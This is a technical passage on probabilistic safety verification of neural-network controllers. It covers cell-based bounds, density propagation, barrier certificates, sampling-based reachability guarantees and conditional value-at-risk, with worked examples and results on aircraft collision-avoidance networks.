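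The probability of a violation varies widely with the start. From x0 = 1 it is 8.3%, ten times the average over all starts, while from any start up to 0.8 it is 0. An engineer who can accept a probability of 1% from any individual start can permit starts up to 0.824, or up to 0.92 if 5% is acceptable.

Such a calculation is rarely possible for a real system, because the average in the recursion is an integral over all possible next states, which usually has no closed form when the system includes nonlinear physics and a neural network. A grid can approximate the integral, but it has the same limit on the number of state variables as it did for V, and it gives only an estimate, which is not enough for a safety argument that requires a bound.

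### Grouping states into cells

One way to bound the violation probability is to divide the states into finitely many cells and track how probability moves between them. Abate, Katoen and colleagues described an early version that approximates the system by a finite Markov chain (a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them) and then checks the chain. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues adapted the idea to learned controllers and made every approximation err towards overestimating the danger.

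Their method assumes that the controller picks from a list of actions and that each action has a finite number of random outcomes. It works like this:

1. Give every cell that overlaps the unsafe set a probability of 1.
2. For every other cell, use a network verifier to find all the actions that the network might choose somewhere in the cell.
3. For each action and each random outcome, find all the cells that the state could move to. Assign the whole probability of that outcome to the worst of them.
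4. Add up the outcomes for each action, and keep the result for the worst action.
5. Repeat until the probabilities stop changing.

The result for a cell is an upper bound for every state in it. In the one-step example, suppose we divide the starts into ten cells and the disturbances into twelve bands, each 0.1 wide. Each band has a probability of 1/12. In the cell between 0.9 and 1, the worst start violates the constraint if w is above 0.5, so the top band counts as a violation. In the cell between 0.8 and 0.9, the worst start violates it if w is above 0.55, which covers half of the top band, but the method counts the whole band. No other cell can lead to a violation, so the bound is 0.2 · 1/12, or 1.67%, twice the exact value. With cells and bands a tenth as wide, the bound falls to 0.92%.

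Katz and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, loosely modelled on the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. The unsafe set is a near mid-air collision, defined as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. An encounter begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the system issues an advisory every second. The intruder accelerates upward, downward or not at all, each with probability one third. The aircraft receiving the advisories responds one second late, and 20% of the time it accelerates in the opposite direction to its advisory.

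They first fixed the intruder's vertical speed at 90 feet per second downward, which made the problem smaller.

| Cells | Time (seconds) | Upper bound on the collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 | 100% |
| 690,000 | 218 | 100% |
| 2.3 million | 565 | 37.2% |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 | 3.05% |
| 12 million | 6,336 | 2.68% |

The networks and the aircraft are the same in every row, so the fall from 100% to 2.68% comes entirely from smaller cells. The first row has small cells only where the advisory changes, which made the network's behaviour precise but left the error in step 3. The next three rows also split cells whose possible next cells had very different probabilities. The last row splits cells where the choice of advisory makes a large difference, and it took four times as long for a small improvement. Dividing the whole space evenly into the smallest cells would have required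 236 million cells.

The analysis of the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound is 6.05% from the worst starting cell, where both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound is 4.73%. Simulations gave somewhat lower figures with the same overall pattern, so the bounds seem reasonably tight. The collision rate of an average flight would also depend on how often each kind of encounter occurs, so these figures don't measure it.

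A worst-case analysis of the same model would probably have shown only that a collision is possible. However, the computation took ten days for a network with only four inputs, and Katz and colleagues do not expect the method to work for controllers that use images.

### Carrying a density along the trajectories

Cells approximate the distribution of the state. A second approach calculates the probability density, which measures how concentrated the probability is around each state. Without the disturbance, the initial states in the example are spread evenly over [0, 1] with density 1. After one step, the states are spread evenly over [0, 0.5], so the density is 2.

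In continuous time, the *Liouville equation* describes this effect. If the state moves at the rate f(x), the density ρ changes along each trajectory according to

dρ/dt = −(∇·f)·ρ

The divergence ∇·f measures how fast neighbouring trajectories spread apart. Where it is negative, trajectories converge and the density rises. The density at the end of a trajectory is therefore the density at its start multiplied by a factor that depends only on the path.

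Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, train a neural network to predict both the path and this factor. The factor does not depend on the starting distribution, so an engineer can change that distribution without retraining. To get a probability, they split the trained network into its linear pieces, bound the density on each piece, and sum density times volume over the pieces that overlap the unsafe region.

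In one test, a robot with a learned controller had to pass an obstacle from an uncertain starting position and speed. As the researchers reduced the spread of the starting distribution from 1.0 to 0.02, the estimated collision probability fell from about 4.2% to 0.00035%. A worst-case method would have reported a possible collision for every spread. In several of their systems, more than 90% of the states were in a region with less than a tenth of the volume of the full reachable set, so the set alone is a poor guide to where the system is likely to be.

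The method has three limits that matter for a safety argument. First, only the starting state is random, and no new disturbances arrive during the run. An unknown that stays constant, such as a steady wind or a vehicle's mass, can count as part of the starting state, but gusts cannot. Second, the bounds apply to the trained network, which only approximates the system. Third, splitting the network into linear pieces worked only for systems with up to four state variables, although the density estimates alone worked for up to 16.

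### Why adding up the steps reports too much

A density gives the probability of being outside the safe set at a single time step. Adding these probabilities over all the steps in a run gives an upper bound on the probability that the run is ever outside the set. The sum can overestimate this probability because it counts a run once for every step it spends outside.

If the one-step example runs for a second step with a fresh disturbance, the state is above the limit with probability 0.833% at the first step and 0.313% at the second. These add up to 1.146%, but 0.081% of runs are above the limit at both steps, so the probability of at least one violation is 1.065%.

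The sum equals the average number of steps that a run spends outside the safe set. If 1% of runs violate the constraint and each stays outside for 20 steps, the sum is 20%. The exaggeration is worst for long violations, and halving the time step roughly doubles it. The recursion avoids this by setting p to 1 as soon as the state leaves the safe set, so it counts each violating run only once.

A cruder shortcut overestimates the violation probability far more. It takes the highest one-step probability of leaving the safe set from any safe state and applies it to every step. In the example, that probability is 8.3%, from x = 1. Adding it up over ten steps gives 83%, and compounding it gives 58%. The true ten-step probability is under 3%, because the controller keeps pulling the state back from the limit and few runs are near x = 1 at any given step.

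### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* bounds the probability for a whole run without calculating it step by step. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average of B one step later is no higher than B now.

The probability that a run from x0 ever violates the constraint is then at most B(x0), for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £5 and only plays games that are fair or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £100.

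In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), Zhi, Wang and colleagues use a second neural network as B. The randomness in their systems is noise in the controller's reading of the state. They train B on a grid of states, then check that it satisfies the conditions everywhere. To cover the states between grid points, they require the third condition to hold with a margin, which they calculate from how fast B, the controller and the physics can change. If the check fails, they add the states where it failed to the training data and try again.

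Some loops have no useful certificate of this kind. If the one-step example ran forever, a series of strong upward pushes would eventually come, and a violation would be certain. For runs of T steps, Zhi and colleagues therefore relax the third condition and let the average of B rise by up to c per step. The bound becomes

P(violation within T steps) ≤ B(x0) + c·T

The term c·T grows with every step, so this bound can have the same problem as adding up the steps. If B is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside, its average in the example can rise by at most 8.3% in a step. That makes c 8.3% and the ten-step bound 83%, the same as the crude shortcut. A function that rises gradually towards the limit can give a tighter bound, because it falls on average when the controller pulls the state back. The paper also gives an exponential bound, which became tighter than the linear one on longer runs.

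Other certificates give a lower bound on the probability of a violation. In tests on four small control problems, including a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the certified ranges contained the simulated frequencies. Finding one certificate for runs of unlimited length took about 5 to 48 minutes on average, depending on the problem. The conditions do not require tight bounds, and a B that equals 1 everywhere satisfies them all but gives no useful bound. Zhi and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the bounds towards the simulated frequencies, which improved the lower bounds on safety by an average of 47.5%. The simulations only guide the training, so a certificate that passes the check is valid even if the simulations were unrepresentative.

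More recent work on closed loops questions the assumption that the disturbance distribution is known. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires a barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability at each step to guarantee safety over a finite run. According to the paper, checking this condition directly is impractical because it requires computing a probability over a disturbance distribution that is often unknown. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with guarantees based on samples.

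### Guaranteed ranges for a network alone

Verifiers can now compute probability ranges for fairly realistic controllers over a single pass through the network. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a Gaussian distribution over the network's inputs, divides the inputs into boxes, and uses CROWN to sort these into safe, unsafe and undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method then splits the undecided box with the highest probability and repeats, sampling the network to place each cut near where outputs change from safe to unsafe.

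On nine of the ACAS Xu networks, this left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after 1 to 6.5 minutes. An earlier tool, ProbStar, left between 4.6% and 12%, and plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours. For one network, the probability of a safe output is between 92.3% and 97.2%, so at least 2.8% of inputs from this distribution produce a wrong advisory. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, between 8% and 65% of the probability remained undecided, so the widest bounds were of little use.

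These figures describe the network, not the closed loop, so a wrong advisory in 2.8% of cases does not mean a collision in 2.8% of encounters. A fixed input distribution is also right for the first step at most, because the network's earlier actions determine which inputs it receives later. One could model the loop by joining the physics and several copies of the network into one large network, with every disturbance as an input. This would work well in the one-step example, where the only inputs are x0 and w. A 40-step run with one disturbance per step would have at least 40 inputs, far more than the nine that already caused difficulty.

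### What a bare probability leaves out

The recursion starts from an indicator function, so it counts a small violation as much as a large one. The one-step example violates its limit in 0.83% of runs, never by more than 0.1. A controller that violated the limit by 2 in 0.5% of runs would score better. Training or selecting controllers by violation probability alone could favour rare, severe violations over more frequent, mild ones.

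The aircraft figures have the same weakness, because an intruder that passes 99 feet away vertically counts as a collision and one that passes 101 feet away does not. Repeating the analysis with a limit of 50 feet would show how many of the near misses come within 50 feet, but it would require another long computation.

The probability of a violation can also be sensitive to the exact position of the limit. Chapman and colleagues cite uncertainty about the boundary as one reason to measure distance from it. Lowering the limit in the example from 1 to 0.95 would raise the probability of a violation from 0.83% to 1.88% without changing any of the runs. The greatest depth would rise only from 0.1 to 0.15.

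Measuring the risk of mild violations requires at least two probabilities, one for any violation and one for a violation deeper than the tolerance. In the example with a tolerance of 0.05, these are 0.83% and 0.21%. The second probability still counts all violations beyond the tolerance equally, so it cannot replace a measure that weights violations by severity.

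## Violation rates from sampled runs

An engineer without equations for a system can often still run it or simulate it with black-box software. Sampling methods fit a set to these runs and give the share of new runs that will stay inside it. They don't need a model of the physics or a formula for the disturbance, but the new runs must come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

The guarantee contains two probabilities, as in "at least 99% of new runs stay inside this set, with 95% confidence". The 99% is the *coverage*, and the remaining 1% is the *miss rate*, q. The 95% confidence allows for an unlucky sample. If many engineers each computed a set from their own runs, at most 5% of them would get a set that misses more than 1% of new runs. Statisticians call such a guarantee *probably approximately correct*. Below, β is the permitted chance of an unlucky sample, so the confidence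 is 1 − β.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three methods that give guarantees of this kind. All three assume that the runs are independent, so the guarantees would not apply to runs recorded on the same windy afternoon.

### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation fits the set and certifies it with the same runs:

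1. Choose a shape with adjustable parameters, such as an ellipse, and choose q and β.
2. Collect N runs and find the smallest set of that shape that contains them all.
3. Calculate from N, q, β and the number of parameters how many runs the guarantee allows you to discard.
4. Discard that many, choosing runs whose removal makes the set smaller, and fit again.

In the one-step example, the shape could be "x1 is at most c", which has one parameter. If no run is discarded, c is the largest x1 in the sample. The true miss rate exceeds q only if all N runs happened to avoid the most extreme q of outcomes, so the guarantee holds when

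(1 − q)^N ≤ β

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs, and guaranteeing at most 1% takes 299. With 100 runs, the engineer can discard one and still guarantee at most 5% with the same confidence.

Shapes with more parameters need more runs. An ellipse in two variables has five parameters, two for its centre and three for its size and orientation. It needs 181 runs, compared with 59 for the single threshold. The formula also requires the constraints to be convex in the parameters, which excludes many flexible shapes.

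### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts with an existing set and resizes it:

1. Choose a score that grows as a run moves outward from the middle of the set.
2. Collect K fresh runs, called calibration runs, and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (K + 1)(1 − q), rounded up.
4. Move the edge of the set to that score.

With 100 calibration runs and a miss rate of 5%, the rank is 96, the fifth-largest score. A new run then falls inside with a probability of at least 95%, but only on average over the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that a particular sample of 100 runs has a 43.6% chance of giving a probability below 95%. When they repeated the calibration 1,000 times, 44.2% of the results fell below 95%.

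They therefore use a stricter version that takes the second-largest score instead of the fifth, and only 3.7% of its results fell short. The stricter sets were 27% larger in volume with 100 calibration runs and 3% larger with 5,000. For a single threshold, this version uses the same formula as scenario optimisation, so it also needs at least 59 runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak prove that the two methods give identical sets when their settings match.

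The many states in a run are not independent of each other. An earlier approach calibrated every state variable at every time step separately and divided the permitted miss rate among them. With 12 variables and 100 steps, a total of 5% leaves about 0.004% for each. To improve on this, *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) gives each run one score, its largest scaled error at any step, so the whole 5% applies to the run.

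### The holdout method

The holdout method tests a finished set on M new runs and counts how many leave it. If k of them do, the bound on the miss rate is the largest q at which k or fewer misses would still have a probability of β. When no run leaves the set, this becomes

q = 1 − β^(1/M)

which is slightly below ln(1/β)/M. At 95% confidence, that is about 3/M, so 100 runs without a miss show that the miss rate is at most 3%.

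The set can have any shape and come from any source, including a neural network, because the engineer does not use the test runs to fit it. However, the engineer cannot choose the miss rate in advance.

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compared the holdout method with *wait-and-judge*, a form of scenario optimisation for non-convex shapes. Wait-and-judge fits the set to all the runs, then removes each run in turn and refits to find which runs determine the result. Both methods used 3,000 runs, with β set to one in a billion.

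| System | Holdout: bound on miss rate | Wait-and-judge: bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator, 2 state variables | 1.8%, in 10–15 seconds | 3.5%, in 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 1.9%, in 35–50 seconds | 5.1%, in 5.5 hours |

The holdout method has to divide its runs between fitting and testing. The 1.8% for the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system that can behave chaotically, came from an even split. The bound was 77.6% with only 10 runs for fitting, which made the set much too small, and 87.4% with only 10 for testing.

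### How the three compare

| | Scenario optimisation with discarding | Split conformal prediction with added confidence | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | required | required | required |
| Convex parameters | required | not required | not required |
| Engineer chooses | number of runs, miss rate, confidence | number of runs, miss rate, confidence | number of runs, confidence |
| Method calculates | how many runs to discard | size of the set | miss rate |
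| Fits the set itself | yes | no | no |

In the 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues fitted an ellipse to 1,500 runs of the Duffing oscillator, then applied the methods to new runs, again with β at one in a billion. With 1,500 new runs, the bound on the miss rate averaged 2.26% for the holdout method and 2.80% for conformal prediction. With 15,000, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. Conformal prediction requires choosing a miss rate before seeing the data. To use the observed number of misses instead, the researchers had to make its guarantee hold for every possible number at once, which loosened the bound.

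They also calculated that conformal prediction with a 95% coverage target needs 72,347 calibration runs to keep the actual coverage within half a percentage point of the target, and 1,047 to keep it within five points. These numbers are high partly because the usual threshold is set to give 95% coverage on average. Huang and colleagues use a stricter threshold, which can guarantee at least 95% coverage at the same confidence with 405 runs, but the set must then extend to the worst of those runs.

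The experiment with 1,047 runs shows a risk of resizing a set. The original ellipse had a volume of about 19.5 and already missed far fewer than 5% of runs. Conformal prediction reduced the volume by 3.2 to bring coverage down towards 95%, while scenario optimisation discarded six runs and reduced it by only 0.2. Shrinking a good set is a mistake when the purpose is to find violations, because the smaller set leaves out the extreme runs.

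Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation when the same runs must produce both the reachable set and its guarantee.

### Runs from another controller

Engineers often record runs before they have trained the final controller. The final controller takes different actions and brings the system to different states, so a guarantee based on the earlier runs may not hold for it.

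Huang and colleagues address this by calibrating the errors of a model instead of the states. Their method fits a linear model to some of the runs. It then predicts each calibration run from its starting state and actions, and records the largest scaled prediction error along the run. These errors determine the size of an error box. The method then uses zonotopes to propagate all permitted starts and actions through the model, adding the error box at each step. The number of calibration runs does not depend on the length of the run.

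The test used a linear system with five state variables and a target coverage of 95%. The calibration runs used random starting states and random actions. The two alternatives in the table calibrate the states directly, one using the fitted model and one without it.

| Test runs | Calibrated errors | Calibrated states, with model | Calibrated states, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the data | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
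| Starts at the corners of the starting set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Actions from a feedback controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts with a constant extreme action | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The prediction errors come from noise and from flaws in the model. A new controller doesn't change the noise, so it can affect the errors only through the model's flaws. If those flaws can change a score by at most ρ, adding 2ρ to the threshold makes the guarantee valid for every controller that stays within the permitted actions. Huang and colleagues cannot yet bound ρ from data, so the high coverage in the last three rows is an experimental result.

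The method achieves this coverage with larger sets, about six times the volume of the alternatives at the final step. One reason is familiar from interval arithmetic. In the one-step example, suppose the model is exact and the permitted actions are those from −0.5 to 0. The prediction error is then just w, and 95% of its values lie within 0.57 of zero. The method combines the largest start, the largest action and the largest accepted error:

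x1 ≤ 1 + 0 + 0.57 = 1.57

It therefore reports a possible violation 0.57 deep, although the true maximum is 0.1. Calibrating x1 directly would give a 95% upper bound of 0.855, which suggests a margin of 0.145. The same data can produce an exaggerated violation or none, depending on which quantity the engineer calibrates.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that checks a controller against conformal intervals for the unknown physics at every step. The paper also uses this check in training to find controllers that keep a high reward and stay provably safe for as many steps as possible. It tests the method in seven settings, including drone control and lane following.

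### Runs from an imperfect simulator

A simulator may also differ from the real system. The method of Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, can allow for a limited difference. It has four steps:

1. Train small neural networks to predict the state at each later time directly from the starting state.
2. Compute the reachable sets of these networks with a set-propagation tool.
3. Simulate fresh runs and measure the prediction errors. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to align the error box with them.
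4. Use conformal prediction to choose the size of the box, and add it to the reachable sets.

The simulator already contains the controller, so the controller's size does not matter. The researchers analysed a quadcopter with 12 state variables over 4,501 time steps and a powertrain with 27 state variables over 4,000 time steps. Both problems were larger than those the set-based tools in the competition handled.

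The target for the quadcopter was 99.99% coverage, with 20,000 calibration runs. The formula selects the second-largest error, which, as with the fifth-largest of 100, guarantees the coverage only on average. The selected threshold has about a 41% chance of covering less than 99.99%. The final sets may cover more than the threshold does, because the other steps also enlarge them.

To allow for a difference between simulator and reality, the method needs a limit τ on the *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event, here an event defined by the prediction errors. With L calibration runs, the method takes the error at rank

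(L + 1)·(1 + 1/L)·(coverage + τ), rounded up

In the powertrain test, the covariance of the real noise was 20% larger than that of the simulated noise, and τ = 4% is a valid limit for this difference. With this limit, 10,000 runs and a target of 95%, the rank rises from 9,501 to 9,902. In effect, the engineer calibrates for 99% in the simulator to be sure of 95% in reality.

Hashemi and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that this correction has no adjusted rank if the desired miss rate is τ or less. With τ = 4%, nobody can certify a miss rate of 3%, however many runs they simulate, so the method is poorly suited to rare violations. If the simulator violates a limit in 0.83% of runs and τ is 4%, the real rate could be as high as 4.83%. The engineer also has to justify τ, which is difficult without data from the real system.

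### How coverage can leave out every violation

Even with perfect data, a set with high coverage can miss all the violations. In the one-step example, 0.83% of runs exceed the limit of 1. The ideal 99% upper bound on x1 is the value c that only 1% of runs exceed:

(1.1 − c)² / 1.2 = 0.01, which gives c = 0.990

The bound is correct, and it lies 0.01 inside the limit. All the violations are among the 1% of runs that it leaves out.

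| Coverage | Ideal upper bound on x1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.855 | margin of 0.145 |
| 99% | 0.990 | margin of 0.010 |
| 99.5% | 1.023 | violation 0.023 deep |
| 99.9% | 1.065 | violation 0.065 deep |
| 99.99% | 1.089 | violation 0.089 deep |
| 100% | 1.1 | violation 0.1 deep |

More runs do not help if the target stays at 99%, because they only bring the computed bound closer to 0.990. The ideal bound crosses the limit only if the target exceeds 99.17%, and the engineer cannot know this figure without already knowing how often violations occur.

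A small batch can also miss the violations by chance. A batch of 100 runs contains no violations 43% of the time, and a batch of 299, the minimum for certifying 99% coverage, contains none 8% of the time. After 100 clean runs, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that violations occur in at most 3% of runs, which does not prove that the controller is safe.

One can measure how often violations occur by applying the holdout method to the safe set itself instead of a fitted set. This only requires measuring g along each run. In 10,000 runs of the example, one would expect about 83 violations, about 21 of them deeper than 0.05. Those counts would give 95% upper confidence bounds of 1.0% on the rate of all violations and 0.30% on the rate of those deeper than 0.05. The true rates are 0.83% and 0.21%, so both bounds are fairly tight.

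The number of runs needed rises as the permitted rate falls. Certifying a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million runs with no violations. Violation counts also do not limit how far an unseen violation could exceed the constraint, however many runs there are.

### Probability mass and distance

To limit the depth of unseen violations, one needs an assumption about how quickly the depth can change. Suppose that the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, that each one is equally likely, and that moving the start by some distance changes the depth by at most L times that distance. In the 2025 paper, Dietrich and colleagues show that if a share q of starts lead to a violation, the deepest one can still reach

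L·q^(1/d)

In the worst case, the violation rises to a sharp peak over a small ball of starting states. A ball of radius s contains a share s^d of the volume, so in many dimensions even a fairly wide ball has very little probability. With L = 1 and a violation rate of 1%, a violation can be as deep as 0.01 in one dimension, 0.1 in two, 0.32 in four and 0.68 in twelve.

Turning the sampled guarantee into a certain one therefore takes many samples. Proving from samples and L alone that no violation is deeper than γ requires on the order of (L/γ)^d samples in d dimensions. With L = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is ten thousand in four dimensions and a trillion in twelve. Dietrich and colleagues add that anyone who knows L could often compute a conventional reachable set instead, and they conclude that making the guarantee certain is rarely worth the extra sampling.

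A similar problem arises when the aim is to recover the whole reachable set. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) measures error by the *Hausdorff distance*. An estimate is within distance r if every reachable state lies within r of the estimate and every state in the estimate lies within r of a reachable one. A set that covers 99.9% of runs can still have a large error, because the remaining 0.1% may end far outside it.

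The analysis covers systems with no new disturbances during the run, such as a fixed controller acting on known physics. It assumes that the starting set has no thin spikes and that the sampling leaves no part of the set with too low a probability density. Let L be a bound on how quickly the system's velocity changes from one state to another. Over a run of length T, the gap between two trajectories can grow by a factor of at most e^(LT). Let n be the number of state variables, and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set.

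Their lower bound applies to every method that works from independent samples. If the number of samples is below

e^(nLT) / 2^(n+1) · (R/r)^n · ln(1/(2β))

then for at least one system in the family, the estimate is off by more than r with a probability above β.

Take four state variables, LT = 1, R/r = 50 and β = 0.05. The bound is

54.6 / 32 · 6,250,000 · 2.303 ≈ 24.6 million

so about 25 million runs are necessary. Halving r multiplies this by 16, and raising LT from 1 to 2 multiplies it by about 55.

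Liu and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough for every reachable state to lie within r of one. With uniform sampling, the number is

4^n · e^(nLT) · (R/r)^n · [ ln(8^n · e^(nLT) · (R/r)^n) + ln(1/β) ]

For the same case, it is about 2.7 trillion. The two bounds depend on r and T in almost the same way, but the gap between them grows more than eightfold with each added state variable. Here they differ by a factor of about 110,000, so they are of little use for planning a test.

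The proof of the lower bound compares two almost identical systems. Each starts from a ball of states with one small hole, located in a different place in each system. The motion stretches the ball and its hole evenly. A sample can distinguish the two systems only if it comes from a place where one has a hole and the other does not. In the case above, that happens about once in 21 million runs, and until it does, no method can tell which system produced the samples.

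This bound is a worst case over a family of systems. The number needed can be much smaller for a controller that pulls trajectories together, like the one in the one-step example. The bound also requires accuracy in both directions. An engineer who fills in both holes gets a set that contains every reachable state but may cause false alarms.

Choosing starting states that are typical of normal operation can increase the estimation error if the dangerous states are at the edge of the starting set. Liu and colleagues sampled a disc of starting states in three ways and used the same estimator each time. With a million uniform samples, the average error was 0.007. When the sampling density fell gradually to zero at the edge, the error was 0.06, and when it fell more steeply, the error was 0.18.

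The lower bound does not apply to methods that choose each new start based on earlier results. The researchers tried one that looks for starts whose runs end far from those already seen, using simulated robot arms with two to four links. At the rates they measured, halving the error would multiply the number of runs by these factors:

| State variables | Independent samples | Targeted samples |
|---|---|---|
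| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

Targeted sampling needs fewer runs, but the number required still rises steeply as variables are added. It also over-represents unusual runs, so the share that violate the limit no longer estimates how often violations happen in operation.

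## Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of runs. It combines the depth and probability of constraint violations in one number. The measure comes from finance, but the loss can be any quantity for which smaller is better.

### The average over the worst runs

The definition rests on a quantile called the *value-at-risk* (VaR). For a loss Y,

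VaR_α(Y) = the smallest y for which P(Y ≤ y) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 5%, at most 5% of runs have a larger loss than this. If the distribution has no jump at the quantile, CVaR is the average loss of the runs at or above it. The general definition also covers jumps:

CVaR_α(Y) = min over s of ( s + E[max(Y − s, 0)] / α )

Here s is a trial threshold. A small increase in s raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(Y > s)/α. The two changes cancel when P(Y > s) = α, so the best threshold is the quantile. At that point the second term is the average excess over the quantile among the worst runs, and the sum of the two terms is the average loss over those runs.

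With α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards 0, it rises to the largest possible loss.

In the one-step example, let the loss be the positive part of the peak violation, max(Z, 0), so that every run within the limit counts as 0. The exact probability of a violation deeper than y is (0.1 − y)²/1.2, and the mean loss is the area under that curve, 0.1³/3.6 or 0.00028. Only 0.83% of runs break the limit. The worst 1% therefore contains all the violations and some zeros, which gives 0.00028/0.01 = 0.028. For α below 0.83%, every run in the worst fraction is a violation, and

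CVaR_α = 0.1 − (2/3)·√(1.2·α)

| Worst fraction α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (mean) | – | 0.00028 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.028 |
| 0.1% | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Worst case | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If an engineer requires CVaR to stay below 0.05, the controller passes at 1% and fails at 0.1%.

### Comparing two controllers

Suppose controller A exceeds its limit by 0.02 in 5% of runs, and controller B exceeds it by 0.5 in 1% of runs.

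| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation | 5% | 1% |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.02 | 0.1 |

A is five times as bad as B by probability of violation. CVaR at 5% reverses the ranking and makes B five times as bad as A, because one in five of B's worst runs is 0.5 over the limit and the rest are at 0. The quantile at this level cannot distinguish the two controllers. In *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) make the related objection that the quantile ignores the shape of the distribution beyond that point.

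An older alternative to conditional value-at-risk is to average an exponential of the loss. When risk aversion is mild, this behaves like the mean plus a penalty on the variance. Variance also increases when some runs end unusually far inside the limit, even though those runs are harmless. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, compared control rules designed under the two criteria and found that the exponential criterion can reduce the mean and variance of the loss without minimising the average of the worst outcomes.

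### Risk-sensitive safe sets

Chapman and colleagues used CVaR in 2019 to define a *risk-sensitive safe set*, which contains the starting states from which the CVaR of the peak violation is at most r:

S(α, r) = all x with CVaR_α(Z) ≤ r, for runs that start at x

In their definition, a state belongs to the set if at least one control rule achieves r. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) also defines the set for a given control rule, the version that suits a learned controller.

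In the one-step example, the worst fraction α of disturbances lies between 0.6 − 1.2·α and 0.6 and averages 0.6 − 0.6·α. For α up to 5%, a run from x0 therefore has

CVaR_α(Z) = 0.5·x0 − 0.4 − 0.6·α

Here Z keeps its sign, so a run that stays inside the limit has a negative value.

| Worst fraction α | Safe starts for r = 0 | Safe starts for r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | up to 0.8 | up to 0.9 |
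| 1% | up to 0.812 | up to 0.912 |
| 5% | up to 0.86 | up to 0.96 |
| 100% (mean) | up to 0.996 | all |

The first row agrees with the backward sets. The safe set grows as α or r increases.

A CVaR of at most 0 also limits the probability of a violation to α. If P(Z > 0) were greater than α, then P(Z ≤ 0) would be less than 1 − α, so the quantile VaR_α(Z) would be above 0. CVaR_α(Z), the average over the worst fraction α, is at least as large as this quantile, so it would be above 0 too.

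The same argument works for any tolerance d. If CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d, the probability of a violation deeper than d is at most α. So when r equals the tolerance, at least 1 − α of runs from any start in the safe set have a mild violation or none. The guarantee is usually loose. From x0 = 0.96 in the example, the probability of a violation deeper than 0.05 is 2.5%, half the 5% allowed.

If Z keeps its sign, margins in some runs can cancel violations in others. From x0 = 0.86, the worst 5% of runs average exactly 0, although half of them break the limit by up to 0.03 and the other half stop up to 0.03 short of it. Using the positive part of Z prevents this, but its CVaR is 0 only if violations have probability 0. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues leave the choice to the user. They keep the sign for a temperature, where the middle of the range is preferable, and use the positive part for water tanks,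 whose whole capacity is meant to be used.

The definition applies CVaR to the peak of the whole run. Other work limits CVaR separately at each time step, which can understate the risk. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a different 1% of runs is 0.5 over the limit. CVaR at 5% is then 0.1 at every step, but 10% of the runs break the limit at some point, so the CVaR of the peak is 0.5.

### Why CVaR over time is hard to compute

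The recursions for worst-case depth and for violation probability store one number per state, which is not enough for CVaR. Whether a run belongs to the worst 5% depends on how all the other runs turn out and on the peak violation it has already reached. A run that is now back inside the limit may have had the deepest violation of all earlier.

Choosing a controller to minimise CVaR raises a further difficulty, called *time inconsistency*. A plan that minimises CVaR at the start may no longer do so after some of the disturbances have happened. Ordinary dynamic programming builds a plan backward from the last step and assumes that each later part is optimal by itself, which can fail for CVaR.

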